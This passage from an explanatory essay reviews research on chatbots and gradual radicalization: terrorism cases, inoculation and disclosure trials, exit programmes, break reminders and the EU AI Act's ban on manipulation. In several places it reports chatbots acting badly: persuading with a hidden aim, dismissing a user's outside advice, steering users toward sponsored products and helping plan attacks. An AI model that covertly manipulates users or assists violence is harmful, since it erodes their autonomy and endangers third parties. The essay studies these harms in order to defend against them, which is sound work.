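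In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI has said that it banned the attacker's account in June 2025 over violent content and didn't alert the police at the time. The attacker was therefore writing about violence some eight months before the shooting. This doesn't show where the ideas came from or whether ChatGPT's replies strengthened them, and no court has yet tested the family's claim. The allegation in the Florida case is that the attacker consulted ChatGPT before the attack, which is also too little to show persuasion.

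Researchers can learn little from a chat log found after an attack without a comparison group, just as they could learn little from the arsonists' attendance at meetings in the earlier example. They would need to know whether attackers use chatbots more than similar people who don't commit attacks, or in different ways.

### What terrorism researchers expect

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague has made the most systematic attempt to collect cases. Its *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026) counts at least eleven extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI, and analyses twelve violent plots in which chatbots helped the attackers. ICCT wanted to know how AI helps with operations, so it looked for plots where AI had done so. The collection therefore can't show how often chatbots turn people into attackers.

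Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, compares ChatGPT with "virtual planners" in *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026). Lone attackers used to get support from these planners, people in conflict zones who contacted sympathisers on social media, tried to motivate them to attack and gave them practical help. Dass thinks some attackers now turn to ChatGPT for that support, though he doesn't say that it has replaced human planners. The public cases show chatbots giving practical help far more clearly than they show chatbots motivating attackers.

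*You Talkin' to Me?* (Allen, 2025) reports that Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism legislation for the British government, warned Parliament about a "terrorist chatbot", which extremists would build specifically to draw people into their beliefs. The Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET) quotes his reasoning, which starts from the popularity of sexual chatbots. If people form strong bonds with software that flirts with them, some might form them with software that recruits them. Chail and the 19 users in the Stanford-led logs formed such bonds, but none of them was talking to a chatbot built to radicalize them. Arya comes closest to such a chatbot, but even it recommended legal means in the simulated tests.

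Other assessments are more cautious. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, calls the steering of users toward terrorist views in private chats a potential threat. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expects AI to make propaganda, recruitment and planning easier without transforming terrorism overnight. VOX-Pol's *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026) compares how four kinds of violent actor exploit AI tools. In its second part, Czerwinsky and Macdonald argue that safety measures and regulation should fit how these actors actually use the tools. The uses recorded so far are mostly planning and propaganda.

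A record could show a chatbot leading someone to violence only if it began before the person held violent views. Courts rarely need records that go back that far, because a prosecutor has to prove what the defendant did and intended, and the early conversations may not bear on that. AI companies are more likely to have them. Moore and colleagues ask the companies to share anonymised records of harmful conversations, and of borderline cases in which nobody reported harm, with independent researchers. With both kinds of record, researchers could compare people whose conversations started similarly and ended differently, which neither biographers of terrorists nor people who collect chat logs have been able to do.

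## Trials of protection against stepwise persuasion

In 1961 the psychologists William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis tried to protect people's beliefs the way a vaccine protects against a disease. They picked beliefs that almost no American disputed, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. Few people have had to defend such beliefs, so a strong argument against them catches people unprepared. Before reading a strong argument against a belief, some participants read arguments supporting it, and others read weak arguments against it with replies. The weak arguments with replies protected people better than the supporting ones. Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023), in *Sixty years later*, repeated the experiment with 679 people and mostly found the same.

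Psychologists call this inoculation, and it usually has three parts. Someone who wanted to inoculate Anna at rung 2 might tell her:

1. A warning: "People you like may try to convince you that violence is justified, and they have convinced others who were as sure as you are."
2. A weakened argument: "They may say that poisoning a river is violence, and that people may use force against violence."
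3. A refutation: "The word means something different in each half. You may use force on a man with a knife because nothing else will stop him in time, and that isn't true of a man asleep in bed."

The warning gives people a reason to prepare a defense, and the refutation supplies arguments they can use. In 2010 John Banas and Stephen Rains pooled 41 experiments and found an average d of 0.43. If the scores are bell-shaped, about two thirds of inoculated people resisted better than the average person who was not inoculated. Anna has probably never had to argue for her belief that it is wrong to burn a man in his bed, just as with the belief about toothbrushing. But she cares about it far more, so the average may not apply.

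### Inoculation against extremist messages

Braddock (2022), in *Vaccinating Against Hate*, tested the method on propaganda with 357 Americans. All but 91 first read a message that warned them about extremist persuasion and gave them counterarguments. Everyone then read left-wing or right-wing extremist propaganda. According to Braddock's conference slides, *The Efficacy of Communicative Inoculation as Counter-Radicalization* (2018), inoculated readers rated the extremist group's credibility at 47 on average, compared with 57 for the others. Their intention to support the group averaged 35, compared with 45. Both differences correspond to a d of about 0.3.

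The inoculated readers also argued back more in their heads. It made no difference whether the warning came from a researcher or a former extremist. In Braddock's statistical model, inoculation was linked to people's intention to support the group only indirectly, through their resistance to the persuasion attempt and their lower opinion of the group. But if the scale runs to 100, as the averages suggest, a score of 45 from ordinary people who had just read one piece of propaganda is suspiciously high. Many of them may not have taken the question seriously.

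The game *Radicalise* comes closer to simulating step-by-step persuasion. The player is the recruitment chief of an absurd organisation that wants to blow up the polar ice caps with nuclear weapons. Over about 15 minutes, the player finds a vulnerable person on social media, gains their trust, cuts them off from friends and family, and pushes them to commit a crime. In *Active inoculation boosts attitudinal resistance against extremist persuasion techniques*, Saleh, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 291 people in Britain to play either *Radicalise* or Tetris.

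| Rating afterwards (1 to 7) | *Radicalise* | Tetris |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How manipulative recruiters' messages were | 6.22 | 5.64 |
| How vulnerable the vulnerable people were | 5.11 | 4.28 |
| How vulnerable the other people were | 2.16 | 2.34 |

The first difference has an effect size of d = 0.71 and the second d = 0.81, both large for research on resistance to persuasion. The third is too small to distinguish from chance, so the players had not simply started to see everyone as vulnerable. However, all six test messages were manipulative, so the trial can't show whether players got better at recognising manipulation or just became more suspicious of messages in general.

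The Tetris players also rated the messages 5.64 out of 7 without any training, so outsiders mostly recognise this kind of manipulation already, at least when it comes from a stranger in a survey. It is harder for Anna because the message comes from someone who cooked her dinner. Saleh and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't establish whether players would resist a real recruiter.

Inoculation can work without mentioning the cause it protects against. The Psychonomic Society's *An ounce of prevention is worth a pound of cure* describes a trial in which 591 people in Britain watched either a video about manipulative techniques, such as hasty generalisation, or one about bitcoin. They then watched an Islamophobic or a radical-Islamist video. According to *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation*, the video about manipulation protected people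 against both, though it never mentioned Islam. Leaving Islam out avoids a common complaint about prevention programmes, that they stigmatise Muslims.

Most of the people in these trials were unlikely targets for extremist recruiters. *Interventions Targeting Misinformation, Disinformation and Malinformation for Reducing and Countering Violent Extremism* (2026), the plan for a systematic review, predicts that most of the studies it finds will be experiments on adults recruited online or at universities. In 2023 some of the game's designers published a field trial from post-conflict areas of Iraq, where participants were more like the people extremists try to recruit. Even so, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and Lavie-Driver write in *The efficacy and effectiveness of counter-extremism interventions* that what makes such methods work outside the laboratory is still poorly understood. One problem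 they list is that people may refuse to take part.

### Warnings about chatbots

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a chatbot that usually argued against their views. Some participants first read a short warning that people can instruct chatbots to persuade or manipulate, and that chatbots may present only one side. The warning reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48%, with a margin of error from 37% to 59%.

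Measured in points, the reduction looks closer to a quarter than a half. Without a warning, attitudes moved by an average of 8.4 points out of 100, and the pooled reduction was 2.1 points. The two calculations weight the experiments differently, and the 8.4-point average is very uncertain, so it's hard to know which fraction is more accurate. Some of the movement in both groups was probably regression to the mean, because the chatbot argued against people's first answers. If so, a quarter and a half both understate the share of real persuasion that the warning removed.

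Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested what a warning has to include. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure users know when they are talking to an AI. In the week before that rule took effect, 1,500 British adults each talked to the same chatbot, which argued for a policy. The information they saw beforehand varied.

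| What participants saw | Shift toward the chatbot's position (points out of 100) |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 12.6 |
| A prominent label identifying the content as AI-generated | 13.1 |
| The same label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The label made no practical difference, probably because it added no new information. At least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% of those who saw no label remembered one anyway. The chatbot's instructions included the position it would argue for, its method, and an order to hide its aim. Reading them halved the effect, whether or not people had supported the policy beforehand.

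About half of the persuasion, 6.3 points, remained. This is close to the 6.9 points that professional canvassers achieved in the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, although the issues and the measure of the shift differed. Participants also had to stay for at least two exchanges, whereas in ordinary life some people would close the window after reading such instructions and be better protected.

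People often don't notice on their own that they are being persuaded. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, only 22.3% of the shoppers whom a chatbot steered toward sponsored books noticed any bias.

Training may also help people resist persuasion. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who spent about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model in training were then less influenced by persuasive AI. They rated their own knowledge of AI more highly afterwards, but neither that nor their trust in AI explained the protection. Since we don't know what did, it's hard to predict whether the training would help against a different kind of persuader.

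None of these trials used a gradual route. The disclosure worked by revealing the position the chatbot was about to defend. A chatbot that led Anna up the ladder could truthfully disclose that it would argue for a petition this week and a sit-in next month without mentioning the fire. Disclosure also can't help when nobody planned the outcome. The companion app that stopped defending feminism in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's tests had no hidden instruction to reveal. Orchinik and Rand's general warning might work better in both cases, since it doesn't depend on a stated goal. In their second experiment, also telling people which side the chatbot would take had no measurable effect beyond that of the general warning.

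### Mentors and exit programmes

Warnings come before persuasion, whereas exit programmes try to help people who are already partly persuaded. The best known is in Aarhus, Denmark, where police and social workers have worked together against radicalization since 2007. The European Commission's *Aarhus model* (2024) lists counselling for individuals and families, mentors, workshops in schools, and talks with mosques. The city also helps people find jobs and homes. This should make leaving easier, since a young man who leaves an extremist circle loses less if he has a job, a home and friends outside it.

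Aarhus became famous for a drop in the number of people leaving to fight in Syria or Iraq, from about 30 in 2013 to one in 2014 and three in 2015 up to late November, according to The Local's *Denmark's 'soft' model for converting jihadists* (2015). Mentoring can't explain all of the drop. The city had set up only about 20 mentor projects since 2013, so even if each had prevented one departure in 2014, about nine of the 29 fewer departures that year would remain unexplained. The talks and workshops may have helped, but the most determined people may also have already left, and the war was changing. Toke Agerschou, who ran the project, said there could be other reasons for the decline.

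Nobody had joined the exit programme for returning fighters by November 2015. About two thirds of the 17 people who had come back were working or studying, but nobody knows how many would have been without the city's help. *The Danish Approach to Countering and Preventing Extremism and Radicalisation* (Hemmingsen, 2015) reported that evaluations in Denmark had examined how well officials carried out the measures, but not what effects the measures had.

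Research elsewhere has the same gap. Lewis, Marsden and colleagues' *Case management interventions seeking to counter radicalisation to violence* (2024) reviewed programmes that give each person a tailored plan of support. It found 47 studies of how the programmes worked in practice and none that met its standard for showing whether they reduced radicalization. Their later review of programmes for young people, *Non‐Criminal Justice Interventions for Countering Cognitive and Behavioural Radicalisation* (2025), found one. In that study, set in an East African city, young people who received support at home as well as group sessions had about 82% lower odds of joining a violent extremist group than those who got only the group sessions. The margin of error ran from 10% to 96%, and the reviewers judged the study to have a serious risk of bias. They add that a lack of evidence doesn't show that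 the programmes fail.

Rare outcomes make this kind of research difficult. If 1 in 100 people referred to a programme would otherwise commit violence, and the programme halved that risk, a trial would need roughly 4,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Withholding help from the comparison group would also be hard to defend.

Evaluators can measure changes in attitudes or daily life instead, but CREST's *Measuring progress in a CVE program* (2025) notes that researchers and practitioners disagree about which changes matter. These changes can also take years. *An Evidence-Informed Theory of Change for Facilitating Disengagement from Violent Extremism* (Spaaij and colleagues, 2025) found that most clients showed no substantial improvement until they had spent at least three years in the programme. Many people leave extreme groups within three years without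 help, as most of Barker's London recruits did, so without a comparison group, evaluators could credit a programme with changes that would have happened anyway.

Interviews at least suggest how outside contact might work. *Preventing Violent Extremism through Mentoring?*, a study of a programme in Quebec, reports that some people broke out of isolation through their relationship with a mentor, but warns that this relationship can repeat bad ones from the past. RUSI's *How Effective Are Mentorship Interventions?*, a review by a British defence think tank, is cautiously optimistic and considers the bond between mentor and client essential. This fits the attachment version of the claim, since someone drawn in by friendship may need another friendship to get out. The review also found that friends from an extremist group are hard to replace.

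### Stopping rules, delays and breaks

Other protective measures follow from the mechanisms described so far, but researchers have hardly tested them.

| Measure | What it should counter | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| See the endpoint before the first step | Hidden destinations | Tested in single conversations, untested on a gradual route |
| Write down a stopping point | Standards that move with each step | Untested |
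| Wait before acting | Pressure and momentum | Untested for extreme acts |
| Consult someone outside the conversation | A single source of facts and approval | Untested with chatbots |
| Take breaks from a chatbot or limit its use | Mutual reinforcement | Untested for persuasion |

Besides the disclosure trial, Paska's petition study offers some support for the idea that seeing the endpoint first helps people resist. Drivers who had first heard a more demanding request for the same harmful cause were less likely to sign. Anna could get part of this benefit by asking what five-year members of the group do now, and by leaving if nobody will tell her. This wouldn't help if the group doesn't yet know what it will later ask of its members.

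A written stopping point follows Quinn's advice to the self-torturer. The nearest evidence comes from research on "if–then" plans, which name a situation and the response to it. In 2006 Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran pooled 94 tests and found that such plans helped people reach their goals (d of about 0.65). Anna's plan might be "If anyone asks me to do something that could injure a person, I will leave the house that day and phone my sister." But the people in those tests still wanted the goals they had planned for, and by rung 6 Anna may no longer want hers. Giving her sister a copy might help, because her sister's standards won't have changed.

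Burger thought a few minutes alone might have stopped many of Milgram's teachers, but nobody tested it. Enforced delay did not remove order effects in the experiment with moral dilemmas. Waiting may do more against the influence of a single conversation, since more than half the effect of a GPT-4o conversation had faded after a month. It would do less in Anna's house, where people would spend the month giving her more reasons.

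Consulting someone else brings in facts and objections that the chatbot didn't choose. The laboratory evidence on dissenting peers is mixed, and those peers were strangers. The order of the conversations may also matter. One of the 19 users whose logs Moore and colleagues studied took acquaintances' opinions back to the chatbot, which dismissed them. It would probably be safer to show a friend the whole conversation and not take the friend's opinion back to the chatbot. Researchers could test this cheaply by randomly assigning people to talk to a friend for ten minutes after a persuasive chat.

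Some companies and lawmakers have already introduced break reminders. OpenAI added them to long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025, and since January 2026 a California law has required companion chatbots to remind users known to be minors to take a break at least every three hours. These reminders may help users sleep, but the AI in Hackenburg's study moved opinions by about 13 points in 14 minutes, so a reminder after three hours would come long after a shift like that could happen.

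Limiting how often people talk to a chatbot might matter more. In the earlier calculation about fading effects, the shift levelled off at about 49 points with weekly conversations and about 17 with monthly ones. Starting a new conversation could also help, because a chatbot tends to stay consistent with its own earlier messages, but that wouldn't work with an app that remembers previous conversations.

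*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a tool that looks for manipulative turns in a conversation and interrupts to alert the user. Its preregistered experiment tested four versions of the tool, which differed in when and how they intervened, against having no alert. With only about 30 people per group, a comparison between two groups would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was at least about d = 0.7, larger than most effects in this literature.

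### The costs of suspicion

A good protective measure has to make people doubt bad arguments without making them doubt accurate ones. The Communication Initiative summarises an experiment with 968 people on *Bad News*, a game that teaches players how misinformation works. Players rated false headlines as less accurate than before and real ones about the same. But in 2023 Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed data from several trials of such games and concluded that players had mostly become more likely to call any headline false, without getting better at telling true from false.

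Orchinik and Rand found no significant drop in people's general trust in AI, but their chatbot was always trying to persuade, so they couldn't check whether a warned person also resists a chatbot that is right. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 12 points when it argued against them. If a warning halved that effect too, people would keep about six points of false belief they would otherwise have lost. In the same experiments, instructing the chatbot to use only accurate claims largely avoided this problem, but only whoever controls a chatbot can give it that instruction.

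Warnings may also wear off. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that their disclosure may have less effect once people have grown used to it. In experiments on *Bad News* published in 2021, Rakoen Maertens and colleagues found that the protection lasted at least three months when they kept testing people, but faded within two months when they didn't. The repeated tests seem to have acted as boosters. Anna's ladder took two years, so she would need many reminders.

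Inoculation also protects whatever someone already believes. Anna's housemates could warn her that her family will try to talk her out of the cause, give her a weak version of her mother's argument, and explain why it is wrong. This is McGuire's method, and it would prepare Anna for her mother's call.

### The European ban on manipulation

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has also banned AI systems whose subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques seriously impair people's ability to make informed decisions. The ban applies only if the technique leads someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A separate clause bans systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation in harmful ways. Companies that break either rule face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide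 annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Parts of the ban fit stepwise persuasion well. It covers systems with a manipulative aim or effect. The harm can be to someone other than the user, such as the plant manager, and according to the law's preamble it may accumulate over time.

The main difficulty is proving that the chatbot caused a decision, since the user made dozens of decisions over two years and could have stopped at any of them. A change of opinion that leads to no decision probably falls outside the ban. It is also unclear whether ordinary sycophancy counts as a "purposefully manipulative" technique when the company only trained its chatbot to please people. The law covers companies outside Europe that offer their systems there, but not systems used only for military or national security purposes. A recruiter who runs an open model on a private computer would also be breaking the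 law, but a fine designed for companies is unlikely to deter them.
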